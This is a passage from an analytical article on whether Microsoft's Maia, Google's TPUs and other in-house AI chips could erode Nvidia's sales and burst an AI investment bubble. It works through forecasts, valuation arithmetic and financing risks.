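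The choice between Maia and Nvidia matters less to memory makers, because they sell about as much HBM either way, though perhaps at different prices. They and TSMC, which makes both chips, would benefit mainly if Maia let Microsoft install more accelerators in total.

Cloud customers could also gain. When Microsoft launched Maia 200, analysts in TechTarget's *Microsoft Maia 200 AI chip could boost cloud GPU supply* expected it to affect how many GPUs businesses could rent. If Microsoft moves Copilot to Maia and rents the freed GPUs to other companies, it can delay buying new ones. Nvidia would then lose future orders even though the GPUs it had already sold stayed in use.

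### Which forecasts can be checked

| Forecast | What would test it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Maia takes about 10 per cent of Microsoft's AI chip spending (Evercore ISI) | A breakdown of that spending, which Microsoft does not publish | Early 2027 |
| Maia's financial effects come in 2027 or later (MarketBeat) | Microsoft's capital spending and cloud profit margins | Quarterly results from spring 2027 |
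| Marvell benefits from Maia (BNP Paribas) | Marvell's custom-chip revenue | Quarterly results during 2027 |
| Nvidia's shares reach $325.78 (average target) | The share price | About November 2027, as targets usually look a year ahead |
| In-house chips gradually take inference sales (Ehsan) | Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | No date given |

The price target will be the easiest prediction to check, but the result will reveal little about Maia, because leadership, China and funding worries can each move Nvidia's shares much further than Maia can. The prediction of gradual erosion needs a number and a date before anyone can prove it wrong. A testable version might be that hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue will fall from 56 per cent to below 50 per cent by January 2028. That fall would count as erosion only if Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers also grew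 more slowly than their total spending on accelerators.

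## Testing the argument that in-house chips could burst an Nvidia-led AI bubble

Five days after Microsoft announced Maia 300, Amir (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain*, asked TechRadar's readers whether "going the Google route" could be "the pin that pops the Nvidia AI bubble". TechRadar gets credit here for the question only. The argument below is a reconstruction of what would have to happen for the answer to be yes:

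1. In-house chips work at very large scale.
2. Other hyperscalers follow Google in using them.
3. Nvidia's sales or profit margins fall short of what investors expect.
4. The fall in Nvidia's shares spreads to the rest of the market.

PC Gamer's earlier article *Could a new generation of dedicated AI chips burst Nvidia's bubble* compared AI with bitcoin mining, where miners used graphics cards until far more efficient specialised chips replaced them. The comparison only partly holds. Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed calculation, so a mining chip needs no flexibility, whereas AI models change from year to year. But nearly all AI models depend on matrix multiplication, which gives chip designers a stable operation to specialise in.

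### Two meanings of "bubble"

The question beneath Amir's headline leaves out Nvidia and is about "the AI bubble", which is different from a bubble in Nvidia's shares. Nvidia's shares are in a bubble if they cost more than the company's future profits will support, while AI spending is in a bubble if companies are putting more money into data centres than the services running there will ever earn.

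A bubble in Nvidia's shares and a bubble in AI investment could each exist without the other. If Google and Microsoft earned good returns on AI while running it on their own chips, Nvidia's shareholders could lose heavily even though the industry was thriving. If AI turned out to earn very little, the data centres would be a bad investment no matter who had designed the chips.

Cheaper in-house chips also make it more likely that Nvidia's shares are overpriced but less likely that AI spending is excessive. If, as in the earlier example, $1 of Maia hardware uses as much power as $3 of Nvidia's, a hyperscaler that had planned to fill a site with $30 billion of Nvidia hardware could fill it with in-house chips for $10 billion. Nvidia would lose $30 billion in sales, but the hyperscaler would have $20 billion less to earn back from its customers. Cheaper chips could therefore burst a spending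 bubble only indirectly, through the fourth step.

### What Nvidia's share price assumes

On 8 November, Duprey (2026), in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*, put the shares at 13 times expected yearly profit. A textbook formula gives a rough idea of what such a price assumes:

price ÷ next year's profit = 1 ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and Nvidia could pay out all its profit, a multiple of 13 implies that profit will grow by about 2.3 per cent a year for ever. By 19 November the shares were roughly a fifth cheaper, which would put the multiple near 10 if profit forecasts had not changed. A multiple of 10 would fit a company whose profit never grew, or one whose profit halved and then grew by 5 per cent a year for ever (0.5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = 10).

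Stocks in a bubble don't usually trade at as low a multiple of expected profit as Nvidia's. In March 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom, shares in the network-equipment maker Cisco cost more than 100 times expected profit. Nvidia's multiple is low because investors doubt the profit forecasts behind it, and Duprey warns that a few shaky assumptions could erase the apparent bargain. If profit came in at half the forecast, an investor who thought they had paid 13 times earnings would have paid 26 times.

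The share price left less room for disappointment when Amir asked the question in mid-October. The shares cost perhaps 16 times the same forecasts, which by the formula implies growth of 3.75 per cent a year. If investors had then lowered their growth expectation to 1.75 per cent, the multiple would have dropped to about 12 and the shares would have lost a quarter of their value, even though they still expected Nvidia's profit to rise every year. In-house chips can therefore lower the share price long before they reduce Nvidia's sales.

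### Google's ten years with its own chips

Google began running its tensor processing units (TPUs) in its data centres in 2015, eight years before Microsoft announced Maia 100. The first version handled only inference, as Maia 200 does. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that it had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor for inference and 80 times the energy efficiency. Later versions could also train models. In December 2024 Google said that TPUs had done all the training and inference for Gemini 2.0, its flagship model at the time.

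The first step of the argument therefore holds for at least one company, but Google still buys GPUs. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* noted, in response to talk of a TPU threat to Nvidia, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, still needs plenty of chips from Nvidia and AMD. Google Cloud rents out GPUs alongside TPUs, and many of its customers have software written for Nvidia's hardware.

Until 2026, other companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's data centres. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Google's cloud revenue for the second quarter of that year was the first to include chips sold to other companies. Customers can now rent TPUs from Google, install complete TPU systems in their own buildings, or go through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

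Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in September that its TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest hyperscaler's. A month later he told investors that Google Cloud had over 100 significant TPU customers and that system sales had been "a meaningful contributor" to quarterly growth, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Google gave no figure for those sales, and Kurian said the rest of the cloud business had also grown strongly.

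The AI company Anthropic gives a better idea of the scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google’s TPU Moment*, went through the filing for its stock-market listing and found three commitments or plans linked to TPUs:

| Anthropic's spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion |
| Google Cloud services, only partly TPUs | $114.5 billion |
| Possible further TPU capacity, 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion |

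The total is $401 billion to $426 billion, or about half of Anthropic's computing commitments. The total overstates the TPU share somewhat, because the filing doesn't break out how much of the Google Cloud contract is for TPUs. The last item is also only an estimate.

Nvidia's other big customers are also interested in TPUs. Parekh relays a report by The Information that OpenAI plans to buy them, and OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to optimise its best models for them. Oracle will start renting out TPUs in 2027, becoming the first big cloud company other than Google to do so. Meta is also a TPU customer, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

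Shan and colleagues also published outside benchmark results for Google's seventh-generation TPU, which Maia 300 lacks. They tested the TPU on long, multi-step agent tasks and measured tokens per dollar at the prices outside customers pay. On the open model GLM-5.2, using eight-bit numbers, the TPU produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. On another model, Kimi K3, it was only competitive with Nvidia's GB300 rack. Nvidia's chips still beat the TPU on GLM-5.2 when they used four-bit numbers, with some loss of answer quality.

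These results show that a company can save money on inference by leaving Nvidia, but those Nvidia chips are all from the generation before Rubin. Tokens per dollar also depend on what Google charges, so part of the TPU's advantage may come from Google accepting a thinner profit margin.

### Could Google build more accelerators than Nvidia sells?

In July 2026 the Taiwanese financial group Fubon forecast that Google would deploy 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, TechSpot reported. Fubon expected Nvidia to supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs that year.

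To reach the top of Fubon's range, Google would have to increase TPU shipments at least fivefold in the three years after 2025. Industry estimates cited on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, put 2025 shipments at two to three million. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) covers a forecast for 2027.

Packaging is one obstacle for in-house chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* described TSMC's advanced packaging lines as sold out through 2027. Google has reportedly turned to Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028, which leaves roughly 9 million to 12 million for TSMC. Intel's version of the process is unproven at this volume. In April, Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) noted that Intel's process was still being qualified, with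 mass production not due until late 2027.

Counterpoint's own forecast is also hard to reconcile with Fubon's. Counterpoint expects TPUs designed with the Taiwanese company MediaTek to approach five million units in 2028 and account for 26 per cent of all in-house AI chips, which implies a total of about 19 million. If Fubon's forecast is right, Google would account for between 63 and 78 per cent of that total.

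The forecast can also be checked against the electricity it would require. Fubon expects the new TPU to have four computing dies, like Maia 300. If each TPU needed as much rack power as a Maia 300, about 1.74 kilowatts, the whole fleet would draw 21 to 26 gigawatts, roughly ten times the data-centre capacity that Microsoft added in the year to July 2025. The TPUs might use less power, and Google's customers would house some of them, but the forecast would still require an enormous amount of data-centre construction.

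Fubon also expects Nvidia's shipments to rise by half, from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028. Google could therefore overtake Nvidia in chip numbers while both companies grew, an outcome that Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, called "not necessarily a problem for Nvidia". The forecast's assumptions about demand are more useful for TechRadar's question, because if AI spending is a bubble, Google's 15 million chips are as much a part of it as Nvidia's 12.4 million.

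### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Amazon has followed Google most closely. Its Trainium chips, announced in 2020, handle both training and inference. Peake says Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of them. Analysts cited by IEEE ComSoc say Amazon is also further along than Microsoft in selling chip capacity to outsiders.

Meta's programme is broader but less mature. In March 2026 it announced four chips, which it develops with Broadcom. The first trains the systems that rank posts and recommendations. The two designed mainly to generate text come later, and Meta plans to deploy the most advanced, the MTIA 500, in large numbers in late 2027. In the meantime it is buying from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

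| | First announced or used | Main work | Outside customers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2015 | Training and inference | Rents and sells | 2–3 million shipped in 2025 (estimates) |
| Amazon Trainium | 2020 | Training and inference | Rents | More than a million running Claude |
| Meta MTIA | 2023 | Recommendations, later text generation | None | Top chip due in late 2027 |
| Microsoft Maia | 2023 | Inference | No present plan to rent | About 300,000 Maia 300s in 2027 (central estimate) |

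Microsoft is keeping Maia for its own services, much as Google did with its TPUs before opening them to cloud customers in 2018, though Microsoft is doing so at a much larger scale.

That makes Maia a limited threat. Microsoft can only reduce its own purchases of Nvidia hardware, while Google can also sell chips to Nvidia's other customers. A company that wants to depend less on Nvidia can now buy Google's chips instead of spending years designing its own. The second step of the argument is therefore more plausible than Microsoft's record with Maia suggests, mostly because of Google.

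### What would make Nvidia fall short

Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, estimated in August that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts for $108 billion in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc. PC Gamer had relayed a report that Google hoped to capture 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue. Nowak's 2027 figure would be about 12 per cent of the $690 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business could bring in over nearly the same months.

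At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia hardware using the same power would have cost $128 billion in 2027. That is more than six times the ceiling for half a gigawatt of Maia, and it excludes the TPUs Google keeps for itself. As with Maia, little of this would be lost revenue for Nvidia as long as it can sell everything it makes.

Prices may matter more. Nowak's figures work out at about $26 billion per gigawatt, roughly a third less than Nvidia charges, and he expects Google to earn a gross margin of 30 per cent against Nvidia's 75. If a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware costs about $10 billion to make, matching Google's price would have this effect:

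| | Nvidia's current price | Price matched to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per gigawatt | $40 billion | $26 billion |
| Production cost | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Gross profit | $30 billion | $16 billion |

A 35 per cent price cut would remove 47 per cent of the gross profit, even if Nvidia sold as much hardware as before. Nvidia probably wouldn't have to cut prices that much, because a gigawatt of Rubin may do more work than a gigawatt of TPUs, and some customers will pay extra to keep their existing software. But Google may be able to charge less in future. Counterpoint says Google is moving part of its chip design from Broadcom to MediaTek largely to avoid a 15 to 20 per cent markup on memory.

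A multiple of 10 already allows for profit to fall by about half, as it does in this example. Nvidia's shares could therefore have withstood a severe price war better in late November than in October.

Google's in-house chips plainly didn't stop Nvidia from growing. Nvidia's revenue was about $5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2016, shortly after Google started using TPUs, and is now more than 20 times that in a single quarter. This growth seems to count against the argument that in-house chips could burst the bubble. But Nvidia's customers couldn't buy a TPU system during nearly all of that time, so it is weak evidence of how Nvidia will do now that they can.

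Nvidia also depends on so few buyers that a change of plan by one of them could matter. Hyperscalers account for more than half of its data-centre revenue, and a small group of AI companies uses much of the hyperscalers' capacity. Parekh notes that, according to Jensen Huang, OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Spread evenly from August 2026, that is about $136 billion a year, or a fifth of the $690 billion. If OpenAI moved a quarter of that spending to TPUs, Nvidia would lose $34 billion a year, well above the one-time ceiling for half a gigawatt of Maia.

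### If the money only moves to other suppliers

A hyperscaler that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own still spends money on AI, because it still needs buildings, electricity, memory and TSMC's factories. On this view, in-house chips change who profits from the boom without ending it. That is a good argument against the idea that they would burst a bubble in AI spending, but it should not reassure Nvidia's shareholders, because the hyperscalers are trying to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

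Cheaper inference could increase total spending. If the cost of a token fell by 30 per cent, customers would have to use about 43 per cent more tokens to spend the same amount (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), and total spending would rise if they used more than that. Growth on that scale is plausible as agents spread. Nvidia's share of it would depend on who had spare capacity. If Maia were cheaper, Microsoft would presumably run new Copilot work on it first.

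Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the division's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Because that profit is calculated after depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment, it is decent evidence that customers will pay enough for AI computing to cover the cost of the machines already in service.

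The worry is spending on future machines. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the quarter, more than its operating profit of $40.6 billion, and Parekh reports that free cash flow was negative. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some running past 2031. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 12 per cent the next day.

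So investors feared AI spending even at Google, the company that has gone furthest along "the Google route". Owning a cheaper chip lowers the cost of each unit of computing, but it doesn't guarantee that Google is building the right number of units. Some of the demand is also less secure than it appears from the revenue figures. Anthropic, which accounts for a good part of Google's future TPU business, has promised to spend far more than it currently earns, and Google is one of its investors.

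### How a fall at Nvidia could spread

Nvidia finances some of the companies that buy its chips. It has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in August it agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's hardware, according to Parekh. Sirois (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's Valuation and Narrative Risk are High Now So Act Accordingly* that even Nvidia's managers admit one such arrangement looks circular.

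In a simplified example, Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $10 billion of revenue and, at its usual margin, $7.5 billion of gross profit. If investors value Nvidia at a multiple of that profit, the deal seems to create far more wealth than it cost. The weakness is that if in-house chips reduced Nvidia's profits, it would have less to invest, its customers would have less to spend, and its sales would fall again.

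IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?* extends this chain, suggesting that hyperscalers and AI developers might eventually have to delay or reduce their building plans. This is a serious risk for AI developers and the smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily. The argument is less convincing for the hyperscalers, which fund most of their construction from profits and bond sales. They could still lose money on their investments. Alphabet recorded a net loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier.

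The autumn provided a partial test. Nvidia's shares lost about a third of their value between the Maia announcement and 19 November, yet the company raised its growth forecast in that period. The fall in the share price evidently didn't lead customers to cancel orders. Five weeks is too short to rule out a slower effect, since customers were still working through contracts and financing arranged earlier.

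Professional investors did become more nervous. The October edition of Bank of America's monthly fund manager survey closed four days before Microsoft's announcement. Some 45 per cent of respondents expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42 per cent didn't, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). In November, 34 per cent named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, up from 23 per cent in October (Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026)).

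The fund managers' other answers suggest that they worried more about debt and overbuilding than about competition between chips. In HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), 38 per cent chose hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, ahead of private lending at 30 per cent. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending. In-house chips should ease both concerns, because a hyperscaler that pays less for each accelerator can borrow less.

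In-house chips could still do damage by leading a hyperscaler to cut its capital spending. Slightly more than half of the fund managers in the same survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. If Microsoft reduced its budget because Maia gave it the capacity it wanted for less money, its customers would notice nothing, but investors might take the cut as a sign that demand for AI was weakening and sell shares across the sector before Microsoft could convince them otherwise.
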